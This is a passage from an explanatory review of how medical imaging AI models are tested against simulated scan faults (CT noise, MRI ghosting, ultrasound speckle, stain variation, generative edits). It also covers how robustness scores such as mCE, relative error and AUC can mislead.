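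Testers who have no projection data can sometimes borrow realistic noise. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) describes how researchers subtracted a full-dose chest CT from a version of the same scan at 10% of the dose. This left an image of the added noise, with its texture and correlations. They then scaled this noise image and added it to the full-dose scan to imitate other doses. If variance is inversely proportional to dose, the scaling factor for a dose D, as a fraction of the full dose, is

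$$a = \sqrt{\frac{1/D - 1}{1/0.1 - 1}}$$

At half the dose, a is 1/3, and at 1% of the dose, it is 3.3. The researchers expect this method to underestimate electronic noise at very low doses. This follows from the variance formula above, where the electronic term grows with the square of 1/n.

### MRI: movement, noise and contrast

An MRI scanner measures how much of each spatial frequency the body's signal contains, rather than measuring pixels directly. Spatial frequencies are patterns of stripes, from broad to fine. The scanner stores these measurements in a grid called k-space. Each entry has a magnitude, which gives the strength of the stripes, and a phase, which gives their position. A Fourier transform adds up the stripes to form the image.

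The scanner usually fills k-space line by line, which can take minutes. If the patient shifts by a distance d partway through, the magnitudes stay the same but the stripes move. For stripes with spatial frequency k, the phase changes by

$$\varphi = 2\pi k d$$

The lines recorded before and after the shift encode different patient positions. If the patient moves back and forth so that every second line has a phase error φ, the Fourier transform leaves the stripes in the right place with |cos(φ/2)| of their original strength and puts a copy, called a ghost, half an image away with |sin(φ/2)| of the original strength.

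A shift of 0.5 mm is enough to produce a ghost. For stripes that repeat every 20 mm, the phase error is 9 degrees and the ghost is 8% as strong as the original. For stripes that repeat every 2 mm, the error is 90 degrees and the ghost is 71% as strong. Sharp edges such as the outline of the skull contain many fine stripes, so they ghost much more than smooth tissue. The motion blur in ImageNet-C mixes each pixel only with its neighbours, so it can't put a copy of the skull in the middle of the brain.

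In *ROOD-MRI*, Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) built a corruption suite for brain MRI with 11 transformations at five severities, including ghosting, random motion, MRI noise and uneven brightness. They found that a repeated piece of skull could land where it resembled a white matter lesion, and models then outlined a lesion that wasn't there. These false lesions can be harder to catch than missed ones, because the total lesion volume may still look plausible.

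The noise in MRI is Rician, not Gaussian. If A is the true signal and n₁ and n₂ are the random errors in its two components, each with standard deviation σ, the pixel shows

$$M = \sqrt{(A + n_1)^2 + n_2^2}$$

In the black background, where A = 0, the average value of M is about 1.25σ. Gaussian noise on a finished image, clipped at zero, raises the background by only about 0.4σ. In bright tissue the two kinds of noise are almost identical, so the choice matters most for dark regions such as fluid in a scan that suppresses its signal. (The formula fits a scanner with a single receiver coil. Modern scanners combine many coils, and the noise can then vary across the image.)

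A bias field is a slow change in brightness across an MRI scan, often because a receiver coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly. To simulate it, a tester multiplies the image by a smooth map b(r), where r is the position:

$$x'(r) = b(r)\, x(r)$$

The same tissue then has different grey levels on the two sides of the head, which no single brightness setting can imitate.

Boone and colleagues chose the severity levels by inspecting many images and drawing on their experience with multi-site studies. They explain that few studies have measured how much image faults vary between sites. So a simulated ghost may have roughly the right physics, but its strength is still a guess. Their noise levels, for example, range from 0.16 to 0.80 times the standard deviation of the image's intensities, and a hospital would have to measure its own scans to know where they fall on this scale.

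An MRI examination usually consists of several series of images, so a tester must choose which ones to corrupt. *MID* (2026) describes a prostate test that added ghosting, Rician noise and random motion to the T2-weighted images but left a second input, a map of how freely water moves in the tissue, clean. This isolates the effect of corrupting one series. But a restless patient may well move during both scans, leaving the model with no clean input.

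Hospitals also choose different scan settings, which changes the contrast between tissues without degrading the image. One way to simulate this is to calculate a scan from a model of the anatomy. *Learning an MR acquisition-invariant representation using Siamese neural networks* (2018) describes scans simulated from 20 model brains with the settings of a 1.5-tesla and a 3-tesla scanner. The simulation left out uneven magnetic fields and pixels that contain a mixture of tissues.

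Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance*, started from real brain scans instead. They worked with FLAIR, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid and that radiologists use to look for multiple sclerosis lesions. Its signal for a given tissue is

$$s = \rho \left(1 - 2e^{-TI/T_1} + e^{-(TR - TE_{last})/T_1}\right) e^{-TE/T_2}$$

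Here ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, and T₁ and T₂ describe how fast the tissue's signal recovers and fades. The operator sets the inversion time TI, the repetition time TR and the echo time TE (TE with the subscript "last" is the time of the final echo). Posselt and colleagues estimated how much of each tissue every pixel contained, calculated the signal for new values of TE and TI, and added back the noise and texture of the original scan.

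Suppose white matter has a T₂ of 80 ms and a lesion has one of 150 ms (illustrative values). Raising TE from 84 to 150 ms cuts the white matter signal to 44% of its original value and the lesion signal to 64%, so the lesion stands out more. A gamma or contrast filter couldn't reproduce this reliably because it gives all pixels of the same grey level the same new value, even if they show different tissues.

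### Ultrasound: the grain in the echoes

An ultrasound probe sends out pulses of sound and records their echoes. Tissue contains many small structures too close together for the probe to separate. Their echoes overlap, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling out in others, which gives the image its grainy speckle. The speckle stays the same if neither the probe nor the tissue moves, whereas electronic noise changes from moment to moment.

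In the raw echoes, speckle multiplies the signal and is therefore stronger in bright tissue. But the scanner then takes the logarithm of the echo strength to fit a very wide range onto a screen. If x is the true echo strength and s is the speckle, then

$$\log(x s) = \log x + \log s$$

In the finished picture, speckle is about equally strong in dark and bright tissue, so the usual speckle formula suits the raw echoes better. The formula also gives every pixel an independent error, whereas real speckle forms grains that can span several pixels.

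Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-robustness test for ultrasound breast nodule neural network models as medical devices*, added gamma-distributed speckle, Gaussian noise and impulse noise to finished images. The models' accuracy fell by about 5% to 40%. Because all the noise was synthetic, these figures measure the models' sensitivity to the noise formulas, and a real scan of poor quality could reduce accuracy by more or less.

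A tester could match the physics more closely by reversing the logarithm, adding speckle with realistic grains, and taking the logarithm again. But the original image already contains speckle, so this adds a second layer. Simulating the echoes from the start avoids this problem but requires a detailed model of the tissue.

### Pathology: focus and stain

In pathology, scanners photograph whole glass slides under a microscope and often lose focus only in places, whereas a blur filter affects the whole picture equally. *An Automated Blur Detection Method for Histological Whole Slide Imaging* (Moles Lopez, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2013) describes locally poor focusing that forces an operator to inspect the slide and choose new focus points by hand. *DeepFocus* (Senaras, Niazi and colleagues, 2018) also reports that scanners often produce blurred areas, which hamper image analysis software. Uniform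 blur may exaggerate the harm because it removes the sharp areas that a model would normally still have. But the harm may be just as great if a small blurred area covers the only tumour on a slide.

A tester with a microscope can also produce real blur by photographing the same cells at many focus settings. A label from the sharpest image then applies to all the others. *Assessing microscope image focus quality with deep learning* describes such a focus stack for cultured cancer cells, with 32 images of each field of view at focus steps of 2 micrometres. The blur grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the plane of focus, so a severity level could be defined as a distance in micrometres.

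The researchers also made synthetic out-of-focus images from the sharpest ones to train a program that grades focus. Comparing these images with the real stack would be a good test of a blur filter, at least for cultured cells. Tissue sections are harder to imitate. Their nuclei lie at slightly different depths, so changing the focus can blur one nucleus and sharpen its neighbour, while a filter blurs both.

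Programs that grade focus could also supply realistic severity levels for simulated blur. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, grades from one such program, ConvFocus, had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.94 with pathologists' grades on two scanners. A hospital could run a program like this over its archive to learn how common each degree of blur is.

The colour of a slide varies because laboratories use different amounts of stain. The usual pair is haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. Stain absorbs light in the same way as tissue absorbs X-rays, so the brightness of each colour channel is

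$$x = e^{-(h\,a_h + e\,a_e)}$$

In the bracket, h and e are the amounts of the two stains, and the a terms are their absorption in that channel. To simulate a different laboratory, a tester takes the logarithm, separates the two stains, rescales each and converts back. With 20% more of both stains, a dark nucleus at 0.20 drops to 0.145 while clear glass stays at 1. A brightness filter that darkened the nucleus by the same amount would also darken the glass. Cui and colleagues instead change hue, saturation and brightness directly, which is simpler but doesn't keep the two stains separate.

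### Comparing simulated scans with real ones

A simulated scan may be based on good physics, look right to a radiologist, or have noise with the right statistics, and still not cause a model to make the same errors as a real scan would. A corruption test has the strongest support when simulated and real scans cause the same errors, but this is difficult to check because it requires many real scans of the same anatomy.

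Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness of a Deep Neural Network-based Multi-class*, solved this problem with a phantom, a life-size artificial body that they could scan as often as they liked. Their network sorted CT slices into four regions: head and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and legs. They scanned one slice in each region 150 times at 25 mAs, their scanner's lowest dose setting, and also scanned at 200 mAs, their clinic's usual setting for high-quality images. The unit mAs measures tube current multiplied by time, which is proportional to the dose.

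To simulate the noise, they scanned each slice 20 times and subtracted the average image. In small overlapping patches, they measured how much of the remaining noise was coarse and how much was fine. They then generated 1,000 noise images with the same local pattern for each dose and scaled them with the square-root rule. The main statistics of the real and simulated noise differed by less than 2%.

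The network also made errors at similar rates on the real and simulated scans. At 25 mAs, noise changed its answer for the chest slice in 57.3% of the real scans and 59.6% of the simulated ones. At 200 mAs, both figures were about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues added the noise to finished images, so even this method can work if someone has measured the actual scanner's noise closely enough.

However, with only 150 real scans, Peng and colleagues could not have detected a difference smaller than about 8 percentage points in the chest result at 25 mAs. They also measured the noise on the same phantom and scanner that they used for the comparison, so the result is little evidence about scanners whose noise has not been measured. Telling a chest from an abdomen depends on large shapes, and they warn that the finding may not carry over to small lung nodules.

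*Assessing radiomics feature stability with simulated CT acquisitions* made a more limited comparison, between the average pixel variance of its simulated images and that of real phantom scans at radiation doses of 1 and 10 mGy. Two images can have the same variance but very different textures.

The best noise level for a simulation can depend on how image quality is measured. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (2024) describes a search for the photon count that best matched real low-dose data. The best count was 200 by peak signal-to-noise ratio and 300 by structural similarity, a setting with about 18% less noise. At every noise level tested, the simulated projection data were closer to the clean data than the real low-dose data were.

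Posselt and colleagues scanned 10 healthy volunteers with five FLAIR MRI protocols. One used middle values of TE and TI, and the other four combined high and low values of each. They simulated these four protocols from the middle one and compared the average signal in each tissue with the real scans. The differences reached 19% in grey and white matter. They attribute deviations of this size to errors or individual differences in T₁ and T₂. Fluid was harder to simulate because its signal is weak.

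This comparison validated tissue brightness but not a model's errors. The volunteers had no multiple sclerosis lesions, so their scans couldn't show whether a lesion detector would fail in the same places. To test a detector, Posselt and colleagues simulated 49 combinations of TE and TI from 20 patients' scans. They found that its performance followed a smooth curve and depended more on TE than on TI. Confirming the curve would require real scans of patients at several settings.

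### Editing images with a generative model

Researchers can also create test images without a formula for the fault. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step, and it can redraw part of a real radiograph using a text prompt. *RadEdit* describes such a model, which Pérez-García and colleagues trained on 487,680 chest X-ray images.

In the acquisition shift test by Pérez-García and colleagues, the X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one collection and those of patients without it from another. A classifier trained on this mixture was 99.1% accurate, but it had mostly learned to tell the collections apart, for instance by the markers that show left and right. The researchers then edited the signs of COVID-19 out of the positive images and kept the markers. On the 2,774 edited images, the classifier's accuracy fell to 5.5%.

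This is almost the reverse of a corruption, because the edit removed the disease, changed the label, and kept the traces of the hospital. Such edits can expose shortcuts that blur or noise would miss. A second test edited out the signs of a collapsed lung but kept the chest drain used to treat it. One classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 17.9%, so it had been detecting the drain. The real test set had 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, while editing produced more than 600.

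The generator may also change parts of the image it was not meant to change. Drains and collapsed lungs usually occur together in the training images, so a generator asked to remove one tends to remove both. Pérez-García and colleagues saw this with LANCE, an earlier method that edits the whole image from a prompt. LANCE also altered side markers and reduced contrast. When they used it to add fluid to healthy lungs, the lung borders moved, so the original outlines no longer fitted the images. Partly for this reason, a good segmentation model's Dice overlap fell from 95.5% on the original images to about 80% on the edited ones.

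*RadEdit* uses two masks to prevent this. An edit mask marks where the prompt applies, and a keep mask marks what must stay the same, such as the drain. With this method, the Dice overlap in the fluid test was 93.9%. But the masks have to be made first. DiffEdit, another earlier method, finds the area to edit automatically, but its masks for collapsed lungs had a Dice overlap of only 18% to 34% with hand-drawn ones.

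Masks don't remove the risk entirely, as Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge. Their generator works on a compressed version of the image, so even the protected areas may lose fine detail. They also discard edits that a second model scores as a poor match for the text, but that model may itself be biased, and it doesn't detect the kinds of artefact that LANCE and DiffEdit introduce.

Their main evidence that the edits were sound comes from another COVID-19 classifier, trained on positive and negative images from the same source. It scored 74.4% on the real images and 76.0% on the edited ones, so the edits did not seem to reduce its accuracy. This supports the edits but isn't conclusive, because the edited set contains only negative images while the real set contains both kinds, so the two accuracies don't measure quite the same thing. The classifier is also wrong about a quarter of the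 time, so its results can't establish that each edited image is free of disease. Radiologists who didn't know which images were edited could check a sample, as they could for a corruption. The check matters more here, because a tester can calculate in advance how much a blur filter will weaken a small lesion, while a generator may erase one lesion, keep another and add a third where there was none.

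## How is corruption robustness scored, and how do the scores mislead?

A suite of 15 corruptions at five severities gives 75 error rates for each model, plus one for the clean images. To rank models, researchers usually reduce these to one or two numbers, which loses information. Some standard scores can make a model look better when it has become worse.

### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object in a photograph more than extra brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow for this by dividing a model's errors by those of a reference model on the same images. If E is the error rate at severity s, the corruption error for corruption c is

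$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{ref}_{s,c}}$$

To calculate the mean corruption error, or mCE, researchers divide a model's error on each corruption by a reference model's error, then average the ratios over all the corruptions. ImageNet-C uses AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, as the reference. Many researchers multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

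Suppose a model has error rates of 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 43% at the five severities of blur, which add up to 120. The reference model has error rates of 20%, 26%, 34%, 50% and 70%, which add up to 200. The corruption error is 120/200 = 0.60, so the model makes 60% as many errors as the reference.

ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 in the tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich, but its scores for individual corruptions ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. Because the mean doesn't show this variation, a hospital with one common image fault needs the score for that fault.

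The choice of reference can change the ranking, because dividing by the reference's error gives extra weight to corruptions that the reference handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case the score is just the model's average error. Suppose model A has average errors of 10% under brightness and 40% under noise, while model B has 20% and 28%. With the always-wrong reference, model B scores better, 0.24 against 0.25. With a reference whose errors are 20% and 80%, model A scores better, 0.50 against 0.675.

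*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average error and the mCE, so readers can see whether the AlexNet reference affects the result. It takes its AlexNet figures from an earlier paper and notes that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. If the images used for AlexNet were processed differently, the mCE partly measures that difference.

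### Relative corruption error

In the blur example, the model was already better than the reference on clean images. Relative corruption error removes this head start by subtracting each model's clean error:

$$RCE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{clean}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{ref}_{s,c} - E^{ref}_{clean}\right)}$$

If the clean errors are 10% for the model and 18% for the reference, the score is (120 − 50)/(200 − 90) = 70/110, or 0.64. The model still does better than the reference, but by slightly less than when clean error isn't subtracted. On this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between AlexNet and the later ResNet models, although ResNet-50's clean error was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%.

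A useless model can get a good relative score. One that calls every image healthy makes the same errors on clean and corrupted images, so it scores 0, which looks like perfect robustness.

The relative score also becomes unreliable when the corruption barely affects the reference. Suppose the reference's errors were 18%, 18%, 18%, 18% and 19%, which add up to 91. Subtracting five times its clean error, or 90, leaves 1. The model's own errors haven't changed, but its relative score rises from 0.64 to 70/1 = 70. If the reference's errors added up to 89, the score would be −70.

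According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), a lower relative score means greater robustness. By that rule, a model that scored −70 would count as extremely robust, even though its error rose from 10% to 43%. The rule works only if the reference model's error rises clearly under every corruption.

### Balanced error in MedMNIST-C

To allow for rare diseases, Di Salvo and colleagues use balanced error in MedMNIST-C. They calculate the share of correct answers separately for each class, average these shares to get the balanced accuracy, and subtract it from 1. With two classes,

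$$\text{balanced error} = 1 - \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced error of 50%, however rare the disease is.

*BioFuse* (Hossain and Harris-Birtill, 2026) combines image features from several medical models and trains a classifier on them. On clean chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, the classifier had an accuracy of 94.9% but a balanced error of 46.1%, hardly better than always giving the same answer. Its AUC was 0.835, so its scores did contain useful information, but the threshold for reporting a finding was probably too high for rare findings.

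Di Salvo and colleagues put balanced error into the two formulas above, again with AlexNet as the reference. They call the resulting scores BE and rBE, and average them over each dataset's corruptions. These are their averages over all 12 datasets, for four of the models:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Fall in points | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 | 100 |
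| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |

VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its rBE of 114 implies a 14% larger loss. ResNet50 lost fewer points than DenseNet121 but has a worse rBE. The likely reason is that rBE averages ratios, so a corruption that barely affects AlexNet can produce a very large ratio and outweigh several corruptions that do much more damage. Di Salvo and colleagues conclude from the rBE that VGG16 suffers a severe drop, but the accuracies in their table don't show a larger drop than AlexNet's.

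### A score of −6.21

Hossain and Harris-Birtill tested BioFuse on MedMNIST-C after training it only on clean images. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, they report a BE of 2.085 and an rBE of −6.210. (They don't multiply by 100, so AlexNet scores 1.)

A negative rBE means that one model's error fell under corruption while the other's rose. The paper's footnote wrongly explains it as BioFuse's error increasing less than AlexNet's. If both errors had increased and BioFuse's had increased less, the ratio would be between 0 and 1.

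According to the same footnote, some artefacts make the signs of pneumonia stand out, which would mean that BioFuse improved on corrupted images. Its other scores make this unlikely as a general explanation. BioFuse's balanced error on clean images was 9.3%, and its BE means that its error on corrupted images was about twice AlexNet's. If BioFuse's average error on corrupted images was below 9.3%, AlexNet's must have been below about 4.5%. AlexNet, an old network, would then have done almost as well on corrupted images as the best earlier method that Hossain and Harris-Birtill list did on clean ones (3.9% error).

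More likely, BioFuse got worse and AlexNet got slightly better. For example, if BioFuse's error rose from 9.3% to 31.3% while AlexNet's fell from 18.5% to 15%, the BE would be 2.1 and the rBE −6.3, both close to the published values. The negative score would then be a sign of poor robustness.

A single corruption may even be responsible for the published average. MedMNIST-C lists 13 corruptions for chest X-rays, and the rBE averages their ratios. If 12 of the ratios were 2, the last would have to be about −105 to give that average. A ratio that far from zero means that one model's error hardly changed, so its size is not a useful measure of the other model.

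The anomaly also improves BioFuse's overall result. Hossain and Harris-Birtill report a mean rBE of 2.07 over the 12 datasets, but it would be 2.83 without PneumoniaMNIST.

Other users of the suite could run into the same problem. The MedMNIST-C toolkit comes with stored reference results, so users don't have to train AlexNet themselves, according to the project's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software. But if a corruption lowers AlexNet's error in those results, the relative score of every model tested with them will be distorted. Users should be able to check the stored results to see whether this happened on PneumoniaMNIST.

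### Effective robustness

Subtracting the clean error treats a fall from 90% to 80% accuracy as equal to a fall from 70% to 60%. But models with different clean accuracies may not normally lose the same number of points. Effective robustness compares each model with what its clean accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it in a study of 204 models and defined it as

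$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta\big(acc_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. β gives the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would have under the shift. To find β, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies for models with no special robustness training and fitted a straight line, using a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer).

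In one published example, one model's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. Suppose the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. A clean accuracy of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, an accuracy of 0.67. A clean accuracy of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, an accuracy of 0.82. The first model's effective robustness is therefore 0.75 − 0.67 = +0.08, and the second's is 0.76 − 0.82 = −0.06.

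High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. Suppose a developer retrains the first model, and it now scores 0.70 on the standard set and 0.68 under the shift. Its effective robustness rises to +0.14, but it is less accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is how much the retraining changed accuracy under the shift. Here that is 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07. They consider an intervention useful only if both values are positive.

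Effective robustness is hard to calculate for most medical tasks because β has to be fitted to results from many ordinary models. Taori and colleagues had 78, but Di Salvo and colleagues tested only five architectures, too few to fit a reliable line for any one dataset.

### Harm that the AUC can't detect

Hossain and Harris-Birtill describe the AUC as a "threshold-independent" measure of model quality. But a hospital uses a fixed operating threshold, so a corruption that lowers every score equally can cause harm without changing the AUC.

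Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 0 for healthy patients, a mean of 1.5 for patients with the disease, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The threshold is 0.75. If a corruption lowers every score by 0.5, the AUC stays at about 0.86, but sensitivity falls from about 77% to about 60%.

| Measure | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
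| Sensitivity | 77% | 60% |
| Specificity | 77% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 5% of patients have the disease | 77% | 88% |

Of every 1,000 patients with the disease, the model now misses about 400 instead of about 230. Balanced accuracy hardly changes because the gain in specificity cancels most of the loss in sensitivity. Plain accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points because most patients are healthy and the model raises fewer false alarms.

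Mixing clean and corrupted images doesn't solve the problem. If half the images in the example are corrupted, the AUC for the whole set is 0.848, compared with 0.856 for clean images alone.

A shift in scores can also lower the balanced error. If a model's threshold is too low for the clean test images, it raises too many false alarms, and a corruption that lowers its scores removes some of them. This might explain how AlexNet could improve on corrupted images in the PneumoniaMNIST test, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

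To detect a shift in scores, a tester needs to choose the threshold before the test, keep it for every corruption, and report sensitivity and specificity separately. Choosing a new threshold for each corruption would hide the harm again. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 would restore both measures to 77%, but a hospital could use that threshold only if it knew which images were corrupted and by how much.

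### Worst-case drop and severe failures

Because averages hide the worst results, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) also reports the largest losses. It tested vision-language models, which take images and text together, on general, non-medical questions. Each model was tested in 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven changes with no severity level, such as turning the image upside down.

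Their worst-case drop is the largest fall in accuracy over all the settings:

$$\max_{c,s}\; \left(A_{clean} - A_{c,s}\right)$$

The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its accuracy on clean images. On the MMBench questions, Molmo2-8B had the largest worst-case drop, at 33.9 points, but only six of its 133 settings were severe failures. InternVL3.5-14B had a smaller worst-case drop of 29.4 points but 12 severe failures. Which model is safer depends on how often each corruption occurs.

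Both measures depend on which corruptions the suite includes. One extreme corruption can give every model a very poor worst-case result. In a medical test, the worst case may also come from a corruption that makes the image's label wrong. Saxena and colleagues partly avoid this by also reporting the largest drop at low severity, which reached 10.8 points on MMBench.

Chance also inflates the maximum loss measured across many corruptions. Suppose each corruption has no real effect on accuracy but changes 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. On a test with 532 questions, the size of Saxena and colleagues' MMMU-Pro sample, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The largest of 133 independent differences would typically be about 3.6 points. For a model with a clean accuracy of 31.5%, the second lowest in their results,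 a loss of 3.2 points is enough to count as a severe failure.

Saxena and colleagues also use the name "relative corruption error" for a different formula. They divide the fall in accuracy by the visual gain, which is the accuracy a model loses when it gets no image. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and a mean relative corruption error of −6.8%. Its accuracy therefore rose by about half a point on average, or two to three questions out of 532, which is too little to show that corruption helps the model. It ranked first of the nine models on this measure but sixth by mCE.

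### Confidence and changed answers

A model can keep the right answer but become much less sure of it, which accuracy doesn't record. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, propose a score for such changes and a test set called BENCH-C, with 849 general multiple-choice questions. They start with the gap between a model's confidence and its correctness:

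$$C = \left|\,\text{correct} - p_{max}\right|$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p_max is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. They also measure uncertainty, S, which runs from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to 1, when all answers are equally likely. If ΔC and ΔS are the changes from the clean to the corrupted image, the Robustness Alignment Score is

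$$RAS = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The notation [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term adds a penalty when a model's confidence becomes both stronger and less justified. The last term reduces the credit for an improvement that comes with more uncertainty.

For example, suppose a model that chooses between "nodule" and "no nodule" correctly predicts "nodule" with 95% confidence on the clean image. The table gives the scores for three possible predictions after corruption.

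| Answer on the corrupted image | Accuracy | C | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nodule", 55% confidence | Still right | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| "No nodule", 55% confidence | Wrong | 0.55 | −0.50 |
| "No nodule", 99% confidence | Wrong | 0.99 | −1.13 |

Accuracy counts the two wrong answers equally, although the last one is a silent failure that would give a doctor no reason to look again. But the RAS gives similar scores to a hesitant right answer and a hesitant wrong one, which could lead to very different treatment. It can therefore supplement accuracy but not replace it.

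Across 13 models tested on BENCH-C, corruption changed 12.0% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by 7.2 points, although 16.9% of answers had switched between right and wrong. Where an answer stayed right, C rose by only 0.019 on average, so the hidden loss of confidence was usually small. The percentages of changed answers overstate how often corruption matters, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which corruption changed the answers of three small models. They also warn against comparing confidence between different families of models.

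The results also show that a fall in accuracy can be misleading on its own. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most accuracy of the 13 models, 11.5 points, but was still the most accurate on corrupted images, at 55.2%. Falcon2 lost the least, 4.0 points, and scored 40.1% on corrupted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich propose a simpler measure of stability, the flip probability, which is how often a small change to the image changes the prediction. It needs no labels, so a hospital could measure it on its own archive. However, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a perfect flip probability of 0.

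### Confidence intervals by patient

A corruption test compares the same images before and after damage, and the confidence interval should use this pairing. Suppose a model is right on 450 of 500 clean images and 435 of the corrupted ones, a fall of 3 points. If b images changed from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

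With b = 25 and c = 10, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. Treating the two sets as if they came from different patients gives an interval from −0.9 to 6.9 points, which wrongly suggests there may have been no fall.

But the formula assumes that each image comes from a different patient. If the 500 images are five slices from each of 100 patients, the model's errors on one patient's slices will probably be similar. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between those errors, the standard error rises by about 48%, and the interval becomes −0.4 to 6.4 points.

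Corrupted copies of test images don't add patients. The breast ultrasound test set in MedMNIST-C has 156 images. Seven corruptions at five severities turn these into 5,460 corrupted images, but the results still depend on the 156 originals. Di Salvo and colleagues average their results over three training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not the effect of which patients happen to be in the test set.

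A bootstrap accounts for both the pairing and the repeated images. The tester draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original set. Each time a patient is drawn, all their images, clean and corrupted, go into the sample. The tester recalculates the score, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

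The same method can show that a relative score is unstable. In each sample, the tester recalculates the rise in error for both the model and the reference. If the reference's rise is close to zero or negative in many samples, the ratio of the two rises will swing between huge positive and negative values, and the tester should report the rises separately instead. The tester needs the reference model's prediction for every image, because a stored average error can't be resampled by patient.

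## How much do medical models lose on corrupted images, and do human readers lose as much?

Published losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's useful accuracy. Part of that range reflects real differences between tasks and models. The rest arises because teams used corruptions of different strengths, and because some models did so badly on clean images that their accuracy could not fall much further.

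### Outlining organs and lesions

The broadest recent results come from MedFM-Robust, the 2026 suite in which Cui and colleagues applied 40 corruptions across eight modalities. Part of it tests MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two medical versions of Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects. They retrained both models on skin lesions, bowel polyps, brain tumours, and the disc and cup of the optic nerve head. They then measured intersection over union (IoU), the area the model's outline shares with the expert's, divided by the area either one covers.

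The losses were small. When Cui and colleagues retrained all of a model's parameters, IoU fell by 0.025 on average, from clean values between 0.83 and 0.95. Across all the retraining methods, IoU fell most on endoscopy images (0.050) and least on brain MRI (0.019). They suggest that brain MRI benefits from more controlled scanning, but this can't have made the corruptions milder, because software added them after the scans were taken.

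Prompts may also have helped the two models, since both can take one, such as a box around the target. If the boxes in the test came from the correct outlines, they gave the models the target's rough location, and the models only had to trace its border.

The largest losses came from OCT-style motion artefacts and light reflections. Among the general corruptions, pixelation caused the largest loss. The OCT result is odd because the only eye images in this part of the test show the optic disc and cup, which experts usually outline on photographs of the retina. Those photographs can't have an OCT motion artefact.

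### The effect of the retraining method

Retraining all the parameters of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each large matrix W of learned parameters as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 16, A is 768 × 16 and B is 16 × 768, so the developer trains only 24,576 numbers, about 4% as many.

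Cui and colleagues report that LoRA nearly doubled the average loss of IoU, from 0.025 to 0.048. Averaging their published results over the five outlining tasks gives more detail:

| Model | Retraining | Clean IoU | Loss, general corruptions | Loss, modality-specific corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | All parameters | 0.910 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| MedSAM | LoRA | 0.833 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
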